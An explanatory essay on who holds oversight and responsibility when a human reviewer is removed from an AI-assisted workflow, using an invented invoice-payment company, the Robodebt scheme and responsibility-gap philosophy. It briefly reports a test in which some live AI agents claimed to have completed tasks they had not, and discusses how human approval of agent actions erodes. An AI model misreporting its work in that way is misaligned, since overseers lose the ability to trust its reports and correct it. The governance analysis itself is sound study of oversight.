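# Who is responsible for oversight when the human reviewer leaves an AI-assisted workflow

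## What a human reviewer is and what responsibility means

A human reviewer is a person who checks an AI system's proposed decision and can stop it before it takes effect. Organisations use reviewers in work such as reading medical scans and shortlisting job applicants, partly to catch the system's errors and partly so that somebody can answer for the result. Review takes time and money, and some organisations have begun to cut it back or drop it. Other people or software then take over the reviewer's checks, or the checks stop.

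In an invented example, a company uses an AI system to read incoming invoices, match each one to an order and propose about 2,000 supplier payments a day. A clerk used to compare every proposal with its invoice and approve it before the company paid. The company has now removed the clerk. The software firm that sold it the AI system is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Its finance director is the accountable owner of supplier payments, the named person who answers for that whole class of automated decisions.

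### In the loop and on the loop

People use the term "human in the loop" loosely. It can mean an annotator who labels training data, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by her causal role. She is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but she can step in to prevent, change or override them.

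Whether a reviewer is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. A clerk who must approve each payment before it is sent is in the loop, because an unattended payment doesn't go out. If the software sends every payment at five o'clock unless the clerk pulls it from the list, the clerk is on the loop. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels places these two arrangements next to each other, as though the second only had slightly more automation, even though the person's causal role is different in kind. The role can also vary by decision, so the same clerk could be in the loop for payments and on the loop for changes to the supplier register.

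Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop oversight by timing. A synchronous overseer can act before a decision takes effect, even if that means holding a batch of payments for a few hours. An asynchronous overseer reads the log afterwards and can only improve later payments. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system runs, such as a maximum amount per supplier, and revises them with experience. Of the three, only the synchronous overseer counts as a reviewer in the sense used here, because the others cannot step in to stop an individual payment.

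Under the causal definition, the invoice company's payments would have stopped if the clerk had simply stopped coming to work. For payments to continue, somebody had to change the process so that they go out by default, and that change was a human decision made by a particular person on a particular date.

### Why a required signature may provide no oversight

A workflow can require a signature even if nobody thinks before giving it. Baum and Laux therefore also require a human overseer to be systematically prepared and able to monitor the process consciously and intervene, so that she substantially reduces the risks from the AI system. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything is a gate but meets none of these conditions. Baum and Laux also hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, because a person who must act for the process to run is part of that process. This distinction seems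 partly a matter of labels, since they accept that one person can hold both roles, and a clerk who reads invoices and rejects the bad ones is providing a real check.

Review is nominal when a person signs off but lacks the time, information or authority to judge. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls much the same thing "fictional human oversight" and proposes that organisations test whether a reviewer can actually slow, challenge and stop the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

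Some of the best data on how carefully people review an AI's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission to take individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. But Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through, received one request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% of those who received it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already handled fifty or more requests.

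Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that the stream of small requests has more to do with the problem than a general unwillingness to say no.

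Drawing on decades of research on automation, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of an automated system also gradually erodes the skills its overseer needs. If so, a clerk who has approved correct invoices for a year is less able to recognise a false one than she was on her first day. Organisations can look for signs of trouble by tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an action and how long they take, as recommended in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. But a low rejection rate may mean either that the reviewer has stopped looking or that the system is usually right. Organisations can find out which by planting a known error, as in the Claude Code study.

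### How a reviewer leaves

The plainest way to remove a human reviewer is for the organisation to abolish the post. More often, perhaps, review shrinks first to samples or exceptions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did both in 2025. Human evaluators had conducted almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews of new features. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cites internal documents showing that the company would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing requirements, and then verify for itself that it had met them. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of youth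 risk and AI safety. In October 2025 Meta cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation. Its compliance chief explained that technology could now handle routine processes, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

Review by exception depends heavily on who picks the exceptions. At Meta, the product teams would decide whether to ask for a manual review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation there, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. The invoice company could have a similar problem if it kept the clerk for doubtful cases but relied on the AI system to flag them. She would then never see the errors that the system made with high confidence.

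A reviewer may also be away for an hour or a week. Payments that need the reviewer's approval will wait during that time, but those the reviewer only monitors, with the power to stop them, will go ahead. IMDA advises organisations to deny actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

Finally, the reviewer may stay at her desk but have so much work that her review is nominal. At 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, the clerk had just over 14 seconds for each. In a real case from the early 1990s, a certifying officer at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) signed off 3,000 to 4,000 payments a month, less than a tenth of the clerk's volume. *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recounts that he checked that the totals matched and that funds were available, and relied on an automated system for the payee's name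 and address. NSF's procedure did not require him to check more. One payment of $115,691, due to the Aerospace Corporation, went to the Aerospace Research Corporation. GAO thought that expecting him to examine the papers behind each payment would be an undue burden.

Signing in bulk can be legitimate. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and* (2002) concerned an official who would sign off the time sheets of several hundred, possibly 1,000, airport employees whom he did not supervise. GAO found nothing wrong with this, because the employees' own supervisors approved the hours from personal knowledge and the official only verified that the data matched and had cleared the automated checks. Such verification becomes a problem when an organisation describes it as judgement of each case.

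### The decision boundary and the binding control

If the AI system misreads an invoice and puts the wrong amount on tomorrow's payment list, correcting it takes a minute. Once the bank has carried out the transfer, recovery depends on whoever received the money. When NSF paid the wrong firm, the firm went bankrupt without returning the money. Releasing the payment is therefore the company's decision boundary, the point at which a proposal becomes an act with effects that are costly or hard to reverse. IMDA calls points that need human approval "action boundaries" and counts payments among the irreversible actions, along with permanently deleting data and sending communications. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to find the decision that turns proposed work into an external effect and to name its owner, because otherwise an escalated case cannot end in a decision for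 which someone is accountable.

A binding control is an automated check that every action must pass and that the AI system cannot skip or overrule. The invoice company could place one between the AI system and the bank to compare the account number on each payment with the one on file for that supplier. If the numbers differ, the control can issue a refusal, which means the payment may not go ahead, or it can pause the payment and send it along an escalation path to a named person with the authority to decide. An instruction to the AI system to compare account numbers would not be a binding control, because the system might fail to follow it.

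Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, distinguish an approval, which a person or an authorised AI agent records, from an allowance, which is permission from their runtime control to go ahead now. A payment can have the clerk's approval and still lack an allowance, for instance because the facts have changed since she signed. They acknowledge that the control can establish that the required evidence is present and consistent with the record, but not that a well-supported assessment is correct, and it routes that question to a person.

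People write the rules that such a control applies, so installing one moves some human work earlier. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) treat this advance work as oversight, provided that the people who set the rules later inspect what happened and revise the rules. They present it as a complement to intervention while the system runs. The rules must specify, among other things, when to call in a person.

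### Four senses of responsibility

Calling someone "responsible" for a payment can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes causing an event, having a role with tasks and duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For the removed reviewer, it helps to distinguish task responsibility, accountability, liability and moral blame. Causation is a background condition for some of these.

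Suppose a fraudster bills the invoice company in a real supplier's name but gives a new bank account. The AI system proposes the payment, and it goes through. When the company removed the clerk, it had given the job of checking changed bank details to a payments team. An operations manager later switched off the team's alerts to speed things up, although the team had warned him of the danger.

| Sense | Meaning | Who bears it here |
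|---|---|---|
| Task responsibility | The duty to see that a function is carried out | The payments team |
| Accountability | The duty to explain a decision and answer for it to others | The finance director, to the board and the auditors |
| Liability | The legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it | The company, which in the ordinary case still owes the real supplier |
| Moral blame | Deserved criticism for falling short of a standard of care | The operations manager |

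The results differ because each kind of responsibility has its own conditions. Porter and colleagues argue that a person deserves blame only if she helped to cause the outcome, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences and fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. The payments team had the task, but it had little chance of doing it without its alerts. Liability in negligence requires a legal duty, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. A debt under a contract requires none of these, so the company can owe the supplier even if it was careful.

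Accountability can also arise without fault. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adopts Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The finance director has to explain the lost payment to the board even if she did everything right. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that the person in charge is also morally answerable, regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Porter and colleagues, however, use "accountability" to mean deserving blame, so in their paper the word implies fault.

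In the NSF case, too, causing the error, being liable for it and having the task of catching it were separate matters. A program officer caused the error by entering the wrong institution code. The certifying officer was liable for the $115,691 by default, because US law makes such officers repay incorrect payments that result from an inaccurate certification. GAO relieved him of liability because he could not have discovered the mistake with reasonable diligence. NSF had not assigned anyone to check that the code belonged to the right firm. The error was found only when the unpaid contractor phoned to ask about its money, and NSF then told its voucher examiners to compare the names and addresses.

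Porter and colleagues describe the "liability sink" and the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an accident absorbs the legal or moral consequences of failures elsewhere. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver, who had been negligent, carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. A clerk kept on to sign 2,000 payments a day would risk the same treatment.

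Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can bear only one of the four kinds of responsibility. It can have tasks, but not legal or moral duties, liability or moral responsibility, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The invoice company can use software to compare account numbers, but it will still need people or organisations to answer for the result. It has to establish who now holds each of the clerk's oversight functions, which are the separate jobs she did within a single approval, such as detecting errors, refusing, escalating and explaining. It also has to establish how much of that work a binding control can perform.

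## The oversight functions that leave with the reviewer

The invoice company's clerk performed eight oversight functions. She detected errors, sought missing information, judged unusual cases, refused some payments and escalated others. She also recorded her reasons, answered suppliers who phoned, and noticed patterns that showed the system needed to change. A company that thinks of her work as comparing numbers will probably replace only that task and lose the other functions.

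### The monitor, decide and intervene loop

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop. The overseer monitors the work, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or leaves things alone. An intervention changes the work, so the overseer goes back to monitoring. In their example, a radiologist spots a false alarm from the AI system, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it and changes the report.

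Oversight happens at three levels. Real-time oversight acts on a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight looks across many outputs and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. One person can work at more than one level. For example, a radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the people responsible for the system that the same error keeps coming back. An organisation that abolishes a reviewer's post can lose this link between levels, which may not appear in any job description.

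### What each function needs and produces

Monitoring begins with detecting errors. The clerk compares the proposed payment with something independent, such as the invoice or the supplier's record, and either finds that they match or suspects an error. Gaube and colleagues point out that the overseer must also notice the available evidence and interpret it correctly. If nobody detects errors, the company learns about them from outsiders, as the NSF did when its unpaid contractor phoned.

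Seeking missing information means responding to a gap or contradiction, such as an invoice with no order number, by finding a fact that the workflow does not contain. The clerk might ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived. This differs from detecting errors, because comparing two records can show that they disagree but often not which one is right. If nobody asks, an assumption takes the place of the missing fact.

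Deciding is hardest in unusual cases, which the rules either do not cover or handle badly. Suppose a small supplier's premises have flooded, and it asks for early payment into a different account. The clerk considers the request and what she knows about the supplier, and decides for a reason specific to this case. Without her, the system is likely to treat the case as ordinary. The EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand over such cases by itself. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way for it to defer to a person.

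To refuse a payment, a reviewer needs a reason to stop it and the authority to do so. A company that has lost this function can detect an error and still send the payment. The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

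Escalating means sending a case that the clerk is unable or not authorized to decide, along with the relevant facts, to somebody who can decide it. If nobody does this, doubtful cases go through on a guess or sit in a queue.

Recording reasons lets another person check a decision and the considerations behind it. A log entry showing only that the clerk approved a payment at 10:32 is not enough for this. Without reasons, the finance director cannot explain the payment to the board, and a supplier whose invoice the company rejected does not know what to dispute.

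Being reachable means a person affected by a decision can ask about it or correct it, and get an answer from someone who can change it. Suppliers often know things that aren't in the company's records. If they can't reach anyone, the company loses that information and the suppliers may lose their only quick remedy.

A reviewer who sees many cases, including refusals and complaints, can notice patterns and request a change to the system. For example, a clerk who has corrected the same misreading of one supplier's invoices five times can ask for a fix. If no one notices the pattern, the company at best corrects each error separately, and the same error comes back the next day.

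### Which functions can move before or after the action

A person has little chance to judge each action when an AI agent takes dozens an hour, and stopping the agent each time would defeat the purpose of using it. Baum and colleagues ask how much oversight can happen at other times. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder to do well, and more of the useful work shifts to planning beforehand and learning afterward.

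One framework divides an agent's operation into three phases: specification, runtime and inspection. During specification, the person in charge writes down the work's purposes, the limits of the agent's authority, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must call in a person. A company that uses an agent to process invoices might specify that the agent should pay valid invoices on time, may not pay more than $50,000 at once, should avoid delaying payments to small suppliers, and must hand over any case in which bank details have changed. During inspection, the person reads what the agent did and revises the specification.

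The company can handle much of the reviewer's work of refusing payments by specifying in advance which ones must never go out. It can also specify checks for any error that somebody can describe beforehand. It can set the triggers for escalation in advance, but someone must still decide each escalated case while the payment waits.

Noticing patterns is a natural part of inspection, and may work better there than in live review. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, the refusals mostly go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but could not have seen it in any single refusal.

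Actions have to be recorded when they happen, although most people who read the record will do so later. The record should not rely only on the AI system's own account. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed they had not. Being reachable matters both during and after the action, but a supplier who gets through before the payment can prevent an error instead of only asking for a correction afterwards.

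Seeking missing information and judging unusual cases can only be done during the action. The company does not know which fact is missing until the invoice arrives, and finding it after payment is too late to prevent the loss. Judgement is hard to exercise in advance because a new fact can overturn a sound rule. The correspondence agent may have permission to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but that permission no longer applies if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues hold that a more complete version of the original rule could not have ruled out such surprises.

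This may be too strong for some kinds of work. A company that revises its rules every month will make many of last month's unusual cases routine, and Baum and colleagues accept that repeated revision could in principle produce a stable set of rules. That seems fairly plausible for supplier payments, although fraudsters would keep producing new cases, but unlikely for decisions about people with irregular work and complicated lives.

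The table below shows which parts of the eight functions are suited to a control and which to a person, for work like the invoice company's. It does not cover how accurately reviewers perform these functions in practice.

| Oversight function | When it can happen | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Rules before, checks during | Both | A control can check every payment for errors that somebody has described; a person may spot one that nobody has described |
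| Seeking missing information | During | Both | A control can hold a payment that lacks a document; a person decides whom to ask and whether to believe the answer |
| Judging unusual cases | During | Named person | The rules are silent or give a bad result |
| Refusing | Limits before, refusals during | Both | A control enforces fixed limits without tiring; a person can stop a harmful payment that breaks no rule |
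| Escalating | Triggers before, decision during | Both | A control can pause and route a case; somebody with authority has to receive it |
| Recording reasons | During, for reading after | Both | A control can log the facts and the rule it applied; a person has to explain her own judgement |
| Being reachable | During and after | Named person | The person affected may know something that no record contains and needs somebody who can change the decision |
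| Noticing patterns | After | Named person | Software can help find trends, but changing the rules is a decision that somebody must own |

No function is assigned to a binding control alone. Even with a fixed payment limit, somebody has to refuse harmful payments that fall below it. The table specifies a named person because a shared duty is easy to neglect. Gaube and colleagues analyzed a hiring case and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

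Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which advance oversight can fail. The person in charge is responsible if the specification leaves out something it should cover, or if she fails to read the records properly afterwards. The provider is responsible if its system cannot turn the specification into something the agent can use, or if the agent does not act on it. One party's responsibility does not reduce the other's, so both can be fully responsible for the same harm. Baum and colleagues concede that documents and scheduled inspections can also become a formality, in which case they would be as nominal as the review they replace.

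### Robodebt before and after automation

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to calculate supposed overpayments of welfare benefits and demand the money back. The process was rule-based and did not use machine learning. The official inquiry found that the software could only apply fixed rules to the data it received and had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The online system had technical faults, but the main problem was a rule that people had chosen. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the specification was wrong, and inspection then failed to correct it.

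That inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), describes how the Department of Human Services worked before automation. Benefit recipients declared their earnings to the department, while employers reported pay to the tax office. The department compared the two sets of figures and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information, and the department might claim a debt only after that.

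The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have needed more than 40 years to review them. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

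Several checks disappeared together. The tax office's figure had been a reason to open a file, but now it was enough evidence for a debt. Officers no longer examined the file or asked the employer for details before the department claimed the money. The recipient got a letter with an income figure and had to go online to explain the discrepancy. Clarke's case study of the scheme describes automated inference, decision and action. He writes that recipients had to "prosecute their innocence" with documents from years earlier.

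Many could not do so. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department posted letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most people would not respond, yet it treated silence as grounds for a debt. People who did respond and confirmed that the annual total was right got no warning that the software would then spread it over the year. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

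### What income averaging got wrong

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people would receive help in any fortnight they had no work. But the tax office's data often gave only a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared for each one.

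Take an invented recipient who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares that she earned nothing in them. Her annual pay is A$26,000, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

The software therefore infers that she failed to declare A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so the supposed overpayment is:

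13 × A$450 = A$5,850

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging is safe only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period, and they are less likely to need benefits for part of that period.

A compliance officer could have resolved this case by asking the employer when the woman had worked. Nobody asked, so the department assumed her earnings were steady. By 27 January 2017, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

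AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. According to the EDPS, however, employees were formally responsible for validating the notices but processed many without proper review because managers rewarded volume. This seems to fit the scheme's manual versions better than the online phase. In a 2015 version, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures when recipients did not respond. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that the Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". But the 2015 version suggests that putting a person back would have achieved little unless that person also had to find out what recipients had really earned.

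### How the warnings failed

By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. One report was about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, told the minister in a letter that averaging produced inaccurate debts. The government defended and continued the scheme. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews in the online phase before 2017 and more than 900,000 in the phases that followed, so about four in five came after the problem was public.

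People could appeal to an independent tribunal, whose members set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. Under its own arrangements, it should have referred such rulings to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and could consider an appeal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Its members could therefore still refuse a debt and explain why for the few people who appealed, but what they learned did not change the system.

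Outside inspection did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. He had relied on the departments' explanations, including one that was untrue. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not by itself establish a debt.

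### Who was responsible

The Royal Commission traced the failure to several people and institutions. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be lawful. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The commission found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It criticised ministers for maintaining that the system had not changed, and public servants for how far they went to please ministers seeking savings. It also found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other institutional checks had been ineffective.

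In a sealed chapter, the Robodebt royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the proposal's development and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

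A corruption inquiry looks for individual misconduct and does not settle who should have been checking whether each debt was real. That used to be the compliance officers' job. Under Robodebt it passed in practice to the recipients, who lacked the officers' legal power to demand information from employers and had no duty to do the government's checking.

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would restore functions that had disappeared. The commission recommended that where government automates decisions, it should provide a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and publish the business rules so that independent experts can examine them. The commission also called for a body to audit automated decisions, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention.

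The government began to undo the debts in 2020. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In 2022, recipients received about A$112 million more from a class action settlement. Their lawyers later appealed against that settlement and negotiated a new one, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payout affects about 125,000 people. The law firm that administers the settlement expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start payments in mid-2028 for people who chose an individual assessment. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement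 approved* (2026) reports a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion that the original package was supposed to save.

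## Whether responsibility can pass from a person to an automated control

Robodebt's software applied a rule that people had written, so investigators could ask who chose the rule, who knew it was wrong and who kept using it. These questions are harder to answer about a system that learns its behaviour from data. Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether such a system can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Suppose the invoice company uses an AI system of this kind and has installed the binding control described earlier, which compares each account number with the one on file. The debate affects the AI system and the control differently.

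### The responsibility gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and by running it as the manual describes, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Both rules assume that somebody was in control. Matthias thinks that learning machines undermine this assumption, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

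1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different actions in light of them.
2. Some machines change their own behaviour as they work, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody else has that control either.
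4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that these machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot guarantee the wait for any single ride. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are normal and do not show that anybody built it badly. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concludes that society faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He also thought the weapon itself could not be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

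Matthias discusses in a footnote whether a human reviewer could close the responsibility gap. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he writes that nobody would need the machine if experts were available. This argument does not hold for much office work, where checking a proposal takes far less time than preparing one. But he also has in mind cases where supervision is possible but too expensive, and expense is a common reason for removing a reviewer.

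The second premise does not apply to every automated check. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older "symbolic" systems, whose explicit facts and rules people can inspect and correct at any time. The invoice company's control is closer to a symbolic system, because anyone can read its rule, work out which payments it will stop, and change it. The argument therefore concerns the AI system's proposals. A fixed rule placed after them restores some of the control that the first premise requires, but not all of it, because the rule will still pass a payment to the right account for goods that never arrived. If the company used a second learning model as its control, the argument would apply to that model too.

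### Whether there is a gap

One reply is that people control more than the argument assumes. The finance director cannot predict which invoice the system will misread, but she can know that it will misread some, and she decides whether to use it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that a manager can be culpable for putting a car on the road when he knows that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. It is arguably the main point for an organisation that removes a reviewer, because the organisation makes that decision in advance and with time to think.

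This reply does not cover a company that took every reasonable precaution and still lost money in a way nobody foresaw. Some philosophers accept that nobody is to blame in such a case and deny that this is a problem. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone involved was careful, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers and courts have a settled idea of reasonable care for bridges but not for AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that nobody did anything wrong when the public would reasonably disagree.

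Peter Königs is also not very worried about responsibility gaps. His paper *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges those who are worried to say more precisely when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are even welcome, because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is wrong. His argument has little bearing on supplier payments, which seldom involve such choices.

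Others deny that the gap exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, holds that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes, and that the practical difficulty is how to deal with them all. Kiener's account seems to fit the invoice company better, since the provider, the finance director and the operations manager could all have prevented a bad payment. But if each expects another to answer for it, the supplier is no better off than if there were a gap.

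Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the original argument covers only one of four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom it is fair to blame | The AI system makes an error that nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain her decision to the people it affects | Nobody can tell a supplier why the company rejected its invoice |
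| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public forum | A benefits agency cannot explain a debt because a contractor wrote the software |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | Nobody realises that checking changed bank details is now their job |

These gaps can also arise without machines that learn. Large organisations have long had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to blame any of them. Robodebt's software did not learn, yet its debt notices left people without an explanation. Closing one gap may leave the others open. An insurance scheme could repay the supplier without giving anyone a reason to prevent the next error, and software's explanations of its decisions are of little use if nobody has the job of reading them.

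When a reviewer leaves, the gap in active responsibility matters most because it opens before anything has gone wrong. It is also the easiest to close, because the company can list the clerk's functions and assign each one to somebody with the time and authority to carry it out.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control", often without saying what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions.

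Tracking requires that a system respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system here includes the people and procedures around the software. To make the condition more exact, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For a supplier payment, the test might be:

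- If the account belonged to the supplier, the company would pay.
- If the account did not belong to the supplier, the company would not pay.

A system can give correct results and still fail such a test. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The company's control could have a similar defect. It checks whether two numbers match, which usually means the account belongs to the supplier. But if a fraudster first persuades an employee to change the supplier's record, the numbers will match and the money will go to the fraudster. Testing the control on a thousand ordinary payments would not reveal this weakness. To meet the tracking condition, the company needs another safeguard, such as phoning the supplier on a known number before changing the record.

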